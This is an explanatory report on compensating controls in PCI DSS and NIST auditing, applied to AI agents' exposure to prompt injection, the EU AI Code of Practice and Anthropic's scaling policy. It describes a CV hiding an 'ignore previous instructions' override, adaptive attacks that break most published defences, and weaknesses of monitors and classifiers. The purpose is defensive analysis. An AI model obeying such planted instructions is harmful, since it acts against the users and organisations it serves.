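# Compensating Controls in Security Auditing and Their Use in AI Risk Management

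## What auditors require of a compensating control

A compensating control is a substitute safeguard that an organisation uses when it cannot meet a security requirement as written. In security auditing, a control is any safeguard, technical or organisational, that reduces a risk. A standard lists the controls an organisation must have, such as encrypted passwords, a separate account for each user and prompt security updates. Some systems cannot comply because, for example, a server is too old for the encryption or the vendor has not yet released the update. The organisation can still pass its audit if it uses another safeguard that protects the system about as well.

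The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers merchants, banks and other businesses that handle payment card data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for federal information systems. Both allow compensating controls only under strict conditions. People who manage the risks of AI systems now reason in a similar way, often without using the term "compensating control".

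### The PCI DSS criteria

The current version of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, 4.0.1 (2024), has twelve principal requirements, each with detailed sub-requirements and the tests an assessor carries out. Appendix B sets the conditions under which an organisation may use a compensating control instead.

First, the organisation must face "legitimate and documented technical or business constraints" that stop it from meeting the requirement. Version 3.2.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) required documentation only for business constraints, but technical constraints must now be documented too. O'Connor and Bloomfield, in the Council's slide presentation *All About INFI*, rule out poor planning and business convenience to please customers as reasons. *Compensating Controls*,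 a guide from the security vendor Tripwire, also rules out the excuse that a qualified employee was on holiday.

The substitute must then meet "the intent and rigor" of the original requirement. Intent means the control objective, which is the purpose of the requirement rather than its method. The PCI Security Standards Council prints the objective beside most requirements and, for the rest, refers the reader to a note on the requirement's purpose. Appendix B does not define rigor, but a natural reading is strictness. For example, if a requirement covers every user, a substitute that covers only most of them has the right intent but too little rigor.

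A compensating control must also provide a similar level of defence. It has to offset the particular risk that the requirement addresses, so general good security is not enough. In the Council's example, administrators' passwords must be encrypted when sent over the network so that nobody can intercept them. If a company cannot encrypt them, requiring complex passwords and locking accounts after failed attempts would not compensate, because these measures make passwords harder to guess but do not stop an eavesdropper from reading them.

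The same company fails for another reason. A compensating control must go "above and beyond" the rest of PCI DSS, and the company already owes complex passwords and lockouts under other requirements. Three sub-rules settle what counts as extra:

- A control that PCI DSS already requires for the item under review cannot serve as a substitute.
- A control that PCI DSS requires somewhere else, but not for this item, may serve.
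- Existing requirements may form part of a substitute in combination with new controls.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire A and Attestation of Compliance* (2008) gives an example of a control required in one area compensating for a gap in another. Two-factor authentication was then required for remote access. A company whose internal systems could not encrypt administrators' passwords could extend two-factor authentication to those systems, because a stolen password alone would no longer open the account. Version 3.2 of the standard added further requirements for multifactor authentication in 2016, according to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), a study of card-security compliance by the telecoms company's consultants. Wherever such a requirement now covers the administrator's login, two-factor authentication is part of the baseline, the set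 of controls that everyone must have. It no longer counts as extra, and the company needs a new compensating control.

A more current example of the combination rule is a company that knows of a vulnerability attackers can exploit through a network interface, but has no security update from the vendor. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests combining three measures: divide the internal network into segments, let only the devices that need the interface reach it, and monitor all traffic to it for intrusions. Together, these reduce the number of machines from which an attacker could exploit the vulnerability and raise the chance that someone notices an attempt, though none of them repairs it.

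An organisation must also address the additional risk it creates by departing from the requirement. This overlaps with the demand for a similar defence, but it focuses on the organisation's own situation.

Finally, the substitute must work "currently and in the future". It cannot make up for a task that the organisation should have done two quarters ago but missed. The PCI Security Standards Council added this rule in version 4.0, in 2022. In an interview the Council published that year, Lauren Holloway, its director of data security standards, called the rule a clarification and said that nobody had ever intended compensating controls to make up for missed tasks. If an organisation misses a quarterly vulnerability scan in March, for example, no later measure can examine the network as it stood then. O'Connor and Bloomfield put such lapses on a separate worksheet, "Items Noted for Improvement",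 and explain the difference with an invented rule that staff must cycle to work every day. A company shuttle bus for bad weather is a compensating control. A worker who misses a day because of a puncture, and then buys a repair kit, has had a lapse and fixed its cause. A worker who rides a quad bike instead of a bicycle has broken the rule.

The standard should be clearer about whether any requirement rules out compensating controls. The 2008 and 2018 texts allowed them for "most" requirements, but their appendices on the subject did not list the exceptions. The 2024 text drops the word "most" and has no such list either. The strongest candidate for an exception is the ban on keeping sensitive authentication data, such as the card verification code or the PIN, after the bank has authorised a payment. The PCI Security Standards Council forbids this "even if encrypted", except for card issuers.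 Tripwire treats the ban as the only requirement that cannot be met with a compensating control. That is a practitioner's reading, but a sound one, because the obvious substitute for deleting the data is encrypting it, which the ban rules out.

### The worksheet, with an example

An organisation must complete a worksheet, Appendix C, for every requirement that it meets through a compensating control. The PCI Security Standards Council printed a completed example in the 2018 edition, and the current form has the same six fields in a slightly different order. The example concerns the requirement that every user have a unique ID. In it, the fictitious Company XYZ runs Unix servers with a "root" account, an administrator's login with unlimited powers.

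| Field | What the organisation records | Company XYZ's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | The technical or business constraint that prevents compliance | The servers stand alone, without a central directory of users (LDAP), so each needs a root login. The company cannot manage that login or feasibly log each user's root activity. |
| Definition of compensating controls | The substitute, and how it addresses the objectives and any increased risk | Users log in with their own accounts and run administrative commands through a program called sudo. It allows only predefined commands and records them in the security log. Users do not share the root password. |
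| Objective | The aim of the original control, and the aim that the substitute meets | Unique logins keep people from sharing credentials and make it possible to say who performed an action. |
| Identified risk | Any additional risk from the lack of the original control | Without unique IDs, the company cannot track all its users. |
| Validation | How the organisation tested the substitute | The company shows the assessor that the sudo settings are correct, that only specified users can run the predefined commands, and that the log identifies them. |
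| Maintenance | The processes that keep the substitute working | Written procedures guard against changes to the sudo settings that would let users run root commands untracked. |

The 2008 version of this example used an older command, su, which switches a user into the root account and logs the switch. It was a weaker substitute because it helps only with accountability, while sudo addresses both objectives in the worksheet. The su command normally asks for the root password, so administrators still share a credential, and they can do anything once inside the account.

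The improved answer still leaves an assessor with questions. Company XYZ's stated constraint is that it cannot feasibly log root activity by user, yet the program it proposes does much of that. The root password still exists, and the worksheet doesn't record who holds it. The list of permitted commands also needs care, because a command that opens a text editor or command prompt with root powers may let a user act outside the log. The form has no field for "above and beyond", so the assessor must judge that from the definition. The restricted list of commands is a better candidate than logging, which would probably not qualify by itself because PCI DSS already requires organisations to log and monitor access.

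### Who judges the substitute

The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) declined to approve individual compensating controls because it is not on site and cannot see the whole security environment, so it leaves the decision to the Qualified Security Assessors it trains. They must evaluate every compensating control thoroughly at each annual assessment. Approval at one company does not apply at another, because a control's effectiveness depends on the other controls around it. Between assessments, the organisation must have processes that keep the compensating control effective. The results of the evaluation go into the compliance report, which the organisation submits to whoever requested it, typically a payment brand or the merchant's bank.

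In June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council published guidance on compensating controls, with completed examples. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS*, a commentary by an audit firm, notes that the guidance introduced no new requirements. Under the guidance, the organisation designs, runs and maintains the control. To keep the assessment independent, an assessor who helped to design or implement the control may not assess it.

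Smaller businesses often have no outside assessor and instead complete a self-assessment questionnaire, in which they can still use compensating controls. Some can fill in the worksheet without external guidance, according to *Which is Better*, a comparison of the options by RSI Security, a vendor. In that case, the business that wants the substitute also judges it, which largely removes the protection of an independent review.

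### The NIST conditions

NIST defines compensating controls as those that an organisation employs in place of baseline controls and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection for a system or organization". NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53B, contains three security baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and one privacy baseline. An agency starts from the baseline for its system and adjusts it, a procedure that NIST calls tailoring. During tailoring, the agency chooses compensating controls after it has set aside the controls that do not apply to the system, so a compensating control always meets a need that the system still has.

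NIST accepts a wider range of reasons than the card industry. An agency may use a substitute when the baseline control is technically infeasible, when it harms the agency's mission, or when it is not cost-effective. The agency then has to:

- choose the substitute from the SP 800-53 catalogue, and look elsewhere only if the catalogue has nothing suitable;
- explain in writing how the substitute satisfies the requirement and why it could not implement the baseline control;
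- assess the risks that come with the substitute, and accept them.

The preference for the catalogue helps reviewers because they get a control with a published description instead of one the agency wrote for itself. In one of the modest examples in SP 800-53B, a small office without enough staff to split sensitive duties between two people might audit more often, train people for their specific roles or screen them more strictly. In another, an agency might add physical security around a device where a screen lock would get in the way of real-time work. An agency may need several substitutes to equal one missing control.

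When tailoring controls, agencies may not remove those that implement applicable federal law, regulation or policy, and the White House budget office can prohibit changes to others.

The two regimes differ most in who makes the final decision. When a business does not assess itself under PCI DSS, an assessor who did not build the substitute control can reject it. Under NIST's procedure, responsible officials within the organisation approve the security plan that contains the rationale for the substitute. Agency officials who also answer for the agency's mission later decide whether to authorise the system, using evidence from assessors. NIST describes this as a decision to accept risk. These officials can weigh a security gap against the work the system does, which a card assessor has no mandate to do, but they are also under more pressure to approve.

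### What a compensating control is not

PCI DSS has a second flexible route, the customized approach, which organisations often confuse with compensating controls. A compensating control is for an organisation that cannot meet a requirement, while the customized approach is for one that could meet it but chooses to reach the objective in its own way. The customized approach takes more work because the organisation must produce a targeted risk analysis and test evidence for each control, and the assessor must devise new tests to fit. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends it only for organisations with mature risk management, and organisations that assess themselves may not use it. An organisation also cannot use a compensating control to make up for a failing customized control because, as Holloway explained in the PCI Security Standards Council interview, the organisation chose the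 design and it has to work.

A company may still use both a compensating control and the customized approach for the same requirement on different machines. Holloway's example was the requirement for protection against malicious software. One type of server might have a constraint and need a compensating control, a second group might run a novel detection system under the customized approach, and a third might meet the requirement as written.

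Layered defence, or defence in depth, is the design principle of using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not expose everything. It applies whether or not an organisation meets every requirement, and Verizon recommends such resilience throughout a card environment. A compensating control is narrower because it compensates for one specified unmet requirement. An organisation that only cites its existing layers will usually fail the "above and beyond" test.

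An exception releases an organisation from all or part of a requirement without any claim of equal protection. Local law can create an exception because it overrides PCI DSS where the two conflict. O'Connor and Bloomfield therefore treat legal exceptions separately from compensating controls.

Risk acceptance is a decision to go ahead with a known residual risk, the risk that remains after all controls are in place, without claiming to have offset it. Appendix B does not offer this option, so a merchant that understands a gap and accepts it has not met the requirement. In NIST's procedure, the agency first finds a comparable substitute and then accepts the risk that remains. NIST adds that compensating controls are not a means to avoid compliance.

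### Use in practice, and the problem of permanence

Verizon has published figures on the use of compensating controls for each year from 2015 to 2023, taken from draft assessment reports. The share of organisations with at least one compensating control was 37.5% in 2015, peaked at 41.8% in 2017, fell to 20.6% in 2018 and stood at 25.4% in 2023. The samples look small. The 2023 results are consistent with a sample of 63 organisations and the 2022 results with a sample of 34, so the rise from 17.6% to 25.4% between those years may mean very little.

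In 2023, 15.9% of organisations used a compensating control for the requirement on secure systems and software, 9.5% for user identification and authentication, and 7.9% for security testing. For five of the twelve principal requirements, including encryption of card data in transit, no organisation used one. O'Connor and Bloomfield show undated counts from a questionnaire for assessor companies, in which the highest count is 123 for identification and authentication, compared with 68 for stored data. Verizon's *The State of PCI DSS Compliance* (2022) records that the largest increase in 2020 was in compensating controls for the control on known vulnerabilities. These findings fit Holloway's remark that compensating controls often serve legacy systems that nobody can update.

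The main criticism is that a compensating control meant to be temporary can stay for as long as the old system does, and the organisation loses its reason to replace the system. RSI Security argues that it is often better to fix the underlying problem, and Tripwire notes that the required analysis sometimes costs more than the repair would. A related complaint is that a compensating control may exist only on paper. Verizon found that many organisations took a "fire and forget" approach to their controls under PCI DSS version 3.2.1, putting them in place and paying little attention to whether they worked.

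The yearly evaluation, the validation and maintenance fields, and the 2026 guidance are a fair answer to the complaint about paper controls, provided that the assessor tests the substitute and does not just read about it. Under the guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council expects documents that make sense without unwritten background knowledge, and warns that an assessor may be unable to validate a control whose documentation is incomplete. A yearly test has limits, though. When Verizon looked at organisations between annual assessments in 2023, only 14.3% had every required control in place, although nearly all had passed before. That figure covers controls of every kind, and Verizon attributes part of the decline to the work of moving to version 4.0, but compensating controls probably lapse between assessments too.

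The requirements do less to stop a compensating control from becoming permanent. Neither Appendix B nor the worksheet contains an expiry date. The PCI Security Standards Council's wording calls for a yearly evaluation of whether the control still addresses the risk, but does not expressly require the assessor to ask whether the organisation could by now have removed the constraint. NIST goes slightly further, suggesting that some technology-related compensating controls may be temporary and last only until the agency updates the system, but it sets no deadline for the update. An organisation that wants its compensating control to be temporary therefore has to set the end date itself.

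## AI agents that cannot be fully protected against planted instructions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads material and then acts through tools, such as an email account or a payment system. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in that material for the agent to follow. Nobody has found a reliable way to stop this inside the model, so every organisation that uses agents shares this security gap. Organisations instead limit what the agent can do and check what it does. These safeguards resemble the compensating controls a company might use when its server is too old to encrypt passwords. Newer servers can encrypt them, but the control that the agent safeguards would replace does not exist.

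### Why a language model cannot keep instructions and data apart

A harmless example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A recruiter's system tells a language model to assess whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and puts the CV in the same prompt. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model does so, the candidate has controlled the system through a document, without having access to the system.

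David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote the post because many security professionals assume that prompt injection is much like SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website inserts the text from a form directly into an SQL command, a visitor who types SQL into the form can read or change the whole database. Developers can fix this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command.

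A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to give instructions priority over data, or mark which part of the prompt is data. David C argues that these methods try to add a distinction to a technology that does not make it, and sees a strong likelihood that prompt injection will never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. This judgement is based on how current models work, so a model built differently could change it.

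SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Better defaults spread only after a decade of data leaks. David C fears that organisations will repeat this pattern with AI. They are worse off in one respect, because they have no complete fix to adopt as website owners did.

As of August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that lists the main security risks in software, still ranked prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications, as Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The small number of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because an assessor cannot tell whether safeguards are working or few attackers have yet had a reason to try.

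### Tests of defences inside the model

The best evidence on how well models can resist attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model produce forbidden content. Developers had mostly tested such defences against fixed lists of old attacks or automated attacks designed without the defence in mind, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and adapt.

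Nasr and colleagues therefore built attacks that adapt. Their automated attacks tried a candidate text, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used the result to produce better candidates. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported success rates near zero.

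Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. In the competition, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

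Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker large computing resources to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also tested each defence alone, so a combination might do better. The gap between 1% and 95% still matters greatly for auditing, because a company that validates its defence with a list of known attacks can show an assessor an excellent result for a defence that a determined attacker would break. David C still recommends marking untrusted text, but only to make attacks harder, and warns against any product that claims to stop them.

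### Safeguards around the model

David C advises developers to rely more on safeguards that follow fixed rules and contain no language model, because a language model can act as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". The designer should therefore assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the agent has, and choose the tools accordingly.

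The simplest measure is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task needs. The recruiter's agent needs to read CVs and record scores, but not to send email or open payroll records. A rule in the prompt telling the agent not to use a tool is no substitute for removing the tool. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cloud provider AWS and the security training organisation SANS call such rules suggestions. They regard default-deny as the real control, under which the surrounding software refuses every action nobody has expressly allowed.

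David C cites a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The rule is easy to check, but it prohibits an assistant that many customers want, one that reads incoming mail and acts on it with its owner's authority.

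Developers can recover some of that usefulness by dividing the work among several agents, as the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) recommends in *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, a supplement published in September 2026. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that organisations should avoid combining access to sensitive data, external communication and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. If a task needs all three, agents with different permissions should share it.

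In the recruitment example, the agent that reads the CVs could have no tools and pass on only a score from one to ten. An ordinary program that never sees the CVs would then book interviews for the candidates with high scores. Hidden text in a CV could no longer make the system email the other applicants' details to a stranger, but it could still raise that candidate's own score.

Filters on the model's input and output are less dependable. David C is wary of blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. An output filter works better when it checks something simple, such as whether the answer is a number from one to ten.

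Human approval requires a person to review a risky action before the agent takes it. The protection depends on how carefully that person checks, and PCI SSC warns that reviewers who trust AI output too much can miss mistakes.

Monitoring comes last because it detects attacks without preventing them, and a log cannot recover data that the agent has already sent. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack, since attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection.

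### What the standards bodies have published

The PCI Security Standards Council first addressed the subject in September 2025. Its *AI Principles* are guidance, sorted into what AI systems must be, should not be, should be and may be. The only "must" is that AI systems comply with every PCI requirement that applies to them. The Council accepts that people often cannot take an AI system apart and understand it, but adds that "this complexity does not remove the need to meet any applicable requirement". The principles list protection against malicious input, including prompt injection, only as a "should".

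The more detailed 2026 supplement centers on "least agency", which limits each AI system to the access and capabilities its task needs, and it calls for controls outside the AI system to enforce those limits. Pogorelec describes two forms of supervision in the supplement. In one, a person approves each task. In the other, the agent works alone under monitoring, with a list of permitted actions, set triggers for shutting it down, and procedures for reversing its changes. If an agent can see unencrypted card data, the Council wants a person to explicitly approve any action involving that data. It also recommends testing early whether an attacker can bypass the safeguards, the kind of test Nasr and colleagues found missing.

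The guidance is not binding. The Council states that the standard takes precedence wherever the two differ, according to IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026). The usual conditions for compensating controls therefore apply to AI unchanged. If an agent prevents a merchant from meeting an ordinary requirement, such as logging, the merchant has to fill in the same worksheet as anyone else. It may fail at the first field, which covers the constraint that prevents compliance. If the merchant could do the work without an agent, an assessor could fairly conclude that it chose the constraint for convenience.

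The "above and beyond" rule would also be a problem. PCI DSS already requires least privilege and logging, so a merchant could offer them as compensating controls only in combination with something new. Isolating the agent on its own part of the network is a better candidate, because PCI DSS does not require a segmented network. Another is a limit on what an agent can spend with a single-use card number, which PCI SSC describes as beyond the scope of its requirements.

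US federal agencies have a baseline for their AI systems because they have one for all their systems. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* notes that agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, which calls for controls from SP 800-53. NIST is now writing "overlays" for AI, which *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls that result from tailoring a baseline. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order now requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

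An outline by NIST (2026) shows what an overlay would look like. It covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will fail or which job candidates will succeed. NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate-impact baseline in place, though it invited other suggestions. Five of the eleven controls in the outline belong to that baseline, and six go beyond it. The overlay for agents comes last in the planned series, which NIST intends to finish in 2027 if it has the resources.

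In the outline, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system-level commands, much as programs check for SQL injection. That can work for commands with a fixed form, but it would not carry over to agents, because a planted instruction in ordinary English has no fixed form.

NIST's procedure allows compensating controls, although PCI SSC's principles, NIST's outline and David C. do not mention them. The moderate baseline includes input validation, partly to keep programs from interpreting content as commands. Input validation cannot fully achieve this for a language model that reads free text. An agency could record input validation as the baseline control it cannot implement, then choose and justify substitutes in the usual way.

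NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and separate from the similarly named Risk Management Framework, sets no baseline of required controls. It describes outcomes, such as identifying and managing the risks of an AI system, and leaves each organisation to choose its safeguards. There is therefore no required control for a compensating control to replace. The same is true of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. An organisation that reports a compensating control under either document should name the policy or standard that contains the original requirement.

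### Judging a substitute that has no original

An assessor can judge whether a substitute for encryption gives comparable protection, because what encryption does is well understood. There is no similar standard for judging safeguards against prompt injection. If the standard is a perfect separation of instructions and data, almost every safeguard fails unless it removes the dangerous tool altogether. Attackers can break most of the defences that models have now, so almost any safeguard would meet a standard based on those defences.

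An assessor could judge the substitute against the control objective, which PCI SSC already expects every compensating control to satisfy. For an agent, the objective might be that text from an untrusted source never causes an action the user has not authorised. The assessor can check this separately for each action. In the divided recruitment system, the safeguards fully meet the objective for sending email, because no text from a CV reaches a program that can send email. They do not meet it for scoring, so the recruiter would need another safeguard, such as a person who reads the shortlisted CVs.

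This is a good answer wherever a fixed rule blocks the action, since the assessor can confirm the rule without knowing how often the model follows planted instructions. It is weaker for filters and human approval, which sometimes fail. The objective does not specify how many failures are acceptable, and the measured failure rate depends heavily on the tester's skill. An organisation that writes its own objective may also choose one that its safeguards already meet.

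The other reply is to measure the damage that a successful attack could do. Suppose a shopping agent holds a single-use card number that works at one merchant for at most £50. The loss on that card cannot exceed £50, however clever the injection, and nobody needs to estimate how often attacks succeed to know that. Other kinds of damage are harder to cap. The harm from leaking medical records or hiring the wrong person, for example, has no obvious upper limit.

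A cap on damage also does not show that the safeguards protect as well as the missing control would, which is what the auditor asked. It shows only that the organisation can withstand a failure. Relying on the cap is risk acceptance, which does not satisfy PCI DSS. David C similarly advises that prompt injection is a residual risk that its owners must manage, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

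Standards bodies would do better to require these safeguards in their own right than to treat them as substitutes. If a standard required full protection against planted instructions, which nobody can achieve, every user of AI agents would need a compensating control. PCI SSC's supplement already recommends the limits on agents in their own right. If the Council made least agency mandatory, with a stated objective and a test, assessors would have a requirement to compare substitutes against, and a merchant that could not meet it could apply for a compensating control in the ordinary sense.

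## Substitute safeguards in the EU Code of Practice and Anthropic's safety policy

The companies that build the most capable AI models already have written security requirements, some in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and others in their own policies. Both the Code and company policies have let developers replace one safeguard with another, on easier terms than the card industry's.

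### The alternative-mitigation clause in the EU Code

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced on the market, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Many of its security rules protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model. These rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

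A company that signs the Code first sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security should withstand. Appendix 4 lists 25 objectives, with specific measures for each. To reduce the risk of social engineering, for example, signatories filter their email for phishing. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory that departs from a listed measure must implement an alternative that achieves the same objective. Under Measure 7.3, it must justify the alternative in the Model Report it gives to the EU's AI Office. The Code calls these substitutes "alternative security mitigations" and does not use the term "compensating control" in the clause.

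Confidential computing, one of the more demanding measures, is meant to prevent unauthorised access to model weights during use. A developer can encrypt weights in storage but normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and then anyone who controls the computer's operating system may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The hardware also provides cryptographic proof, called attestation, that the environment is genuine.

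Suppose a developer's chips do not support this. The developer might instead run the model on dedicated machines, give administrators access only with a colleague's approval, and limit how fast data can leave the network. The approval rule stops a lone administrator from reading the memory. The data limit makes the weights harder to steal, but it does not meet the objective of preventing access. Neither measure stops an attacker who has taken over the operating system, so the developer would also have to address that attack, perhaps by allowing only approved software to run on the machines, and explain why this was enough.

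The Code would require much of this package anyway. Signatories must separately restrict who can access the weights and harden the interfaces to them, for instance by limiting the rate of output. The Code has no "above and beyond" rule to stop a developer from counting these controls again. It also requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a developer could argue that it was not appropriate and that there was therefore no departure to justify.

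The clause is closer to the PCI DSS customized approach, in which an organisation chooses its own way to meet an objective, than to a compensating control. A signatory does not have to prove that it cannot use the listed measure. Measure 6.2 mentions a company's organisation and digital infrastructure only as examples of reasons for using a different one. The preamble even encourages some departures, since it treats equal or better results by more efficient means as an advance in the state of the art. However, the Code requires less evidence than the customized approach. A signatory must justify its alternative, but the clause does not require a separate risk analysis or a new test of the alternative.

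### Who reviews the alternative

Signatories must send the justification to the European Commission's AI Office in the full Model Report, which is due by the time they release the model and may be redacted only where national security law requires it. The Code does not require them to wait for approval. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the overall risk is acceptable, but it need not include the justification for a substitute security measure. The AI Office may therefore learn of the substitute only after the model is on the market.

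The Code also does not guarantee an outside security review. Appendix 4 includes regular external reviews for companies whose internal expertise is inadequate, which leaves each company to judge whether its own expertise is adequate.

Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's obligations on these companies, including by fining them. A company that relies on the Code to show compliance therefore has a legal reason to choose its substitutes carefully. The AI Office's ability to examine those substitutes closely depends partly on its staff. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

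### Trusted users and interim measures at Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used the auditors' term in October 2024. It planned to adjust its safeguards for some partners and wrote that vetting those partners "will act as a compensating control". The plans were for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

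Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the same reasoning without the term "compensating control". The policy allowed the company to give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards if it showed that "an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". Its examples included vetting, secure access, monitoring and logging.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are language models that read requests and answers and block those that could help someone make biological weapons. Classifiers can also block a vaccine researcher's legitimate question. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions from some classifiers for organisations that have an established relationship with Anthropic and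 pass checks on their legitimacy, basic security and record of following the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can switch the classifiers back on.

This arrangement has most of the parts of a compensating control, including a reason why the normal safeguard does not fit and a requirement for equal protection. Vetting also has the same objective as the classifiers, which is to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it. It is harder to tell whether vetting is as strong, because an organisation that deserves its exemption may still have a malicious employee or have a password stolen. Monitoring might catch the misuse, but perhaps only after the model has answered. In the implementation report, Anthropic describes the criteria for exemptions but does not compare the strength of vetting with that of the classifiers, and it refers readers to a separate report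 on whether its deployment safeguards are sufficient.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a more recent product, combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). If Anthropic keeps no record of a customer's conversations, investigators cannot search them later, so the monitoring has to detect misuse as it happens. The monitoring would compensate for the missing logs only if it caught about as much misuse as investigators would have found in them.

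Another clause in version 2.2 was even closer to a compensating control. If a model required ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures. These had to give "the same level of assurance" but be faster or simpler to implement. For example, Anthropic could block some answers, use a weaker model for a risky subject, or store the weights on an isolated network. The policy set no end date for the interim measures, but they would last only until the full safeguards were ready, which is a clearer end point than PCI DSS provides. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the gap was in security, delete the weights.

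By contrast, partners that run Anthropic's models on their own systems must have "equivalent security controls", such as multifactor authentication, code review by several people and audit logs. Anthropic uses many of the same controls, so this rule mostly extends its own requirements to partners rather than letting them substitute other safeguards.

### Exclusions and exceptions

Anthropic dealt with the risk from its own staff by narrowing its ASL-3 security requirement. ASL-3 security should protect model weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and ordinary employees. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

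Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threats behind ASL-3 involve many people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak that works on almost any question is more likely to cause that than theft of the weights is. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore add little to the risk.

That may be correct, but it is an argument for a smaller requirement and does not offset the risk from these insiders. Under NIST's procedure, an agency decides which controls apply before it chooses any compensating controls, and Anthropic's exclusion belongs to that earlier step. Anthropic could instead have argued that its access controls were a substitute. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. An assessor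 could then have asked whether these controls would stop two insiders working together.

The implementation report also refers to "exceptions and bypasses" to Anthropic's controls, which the company planned to resolve and reduce. It also wanted to measure better whether staff resolved exceptions on time. Tracking and reducing exceptions is sensible, since nobody claims that they give equal protection. The report does not include a count of them, so outsiders cannot use it to judge later progress.

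### What changed in version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, contains neither the equivalence test for trusted users nor the clause on interim measures. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including the exemptions for trusted users. For more capable future models, however, it no longer lists specific controls, an approach it found "overly rigid". It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not lead to catastrophe, and leaves the means to them.

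A compensating control has nothing to replace if no control is required. The closest remaining rule concerns Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards described in a report, it must track and report any noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. This standard is weaker than equivalence, and the public may learn of a change only months later.

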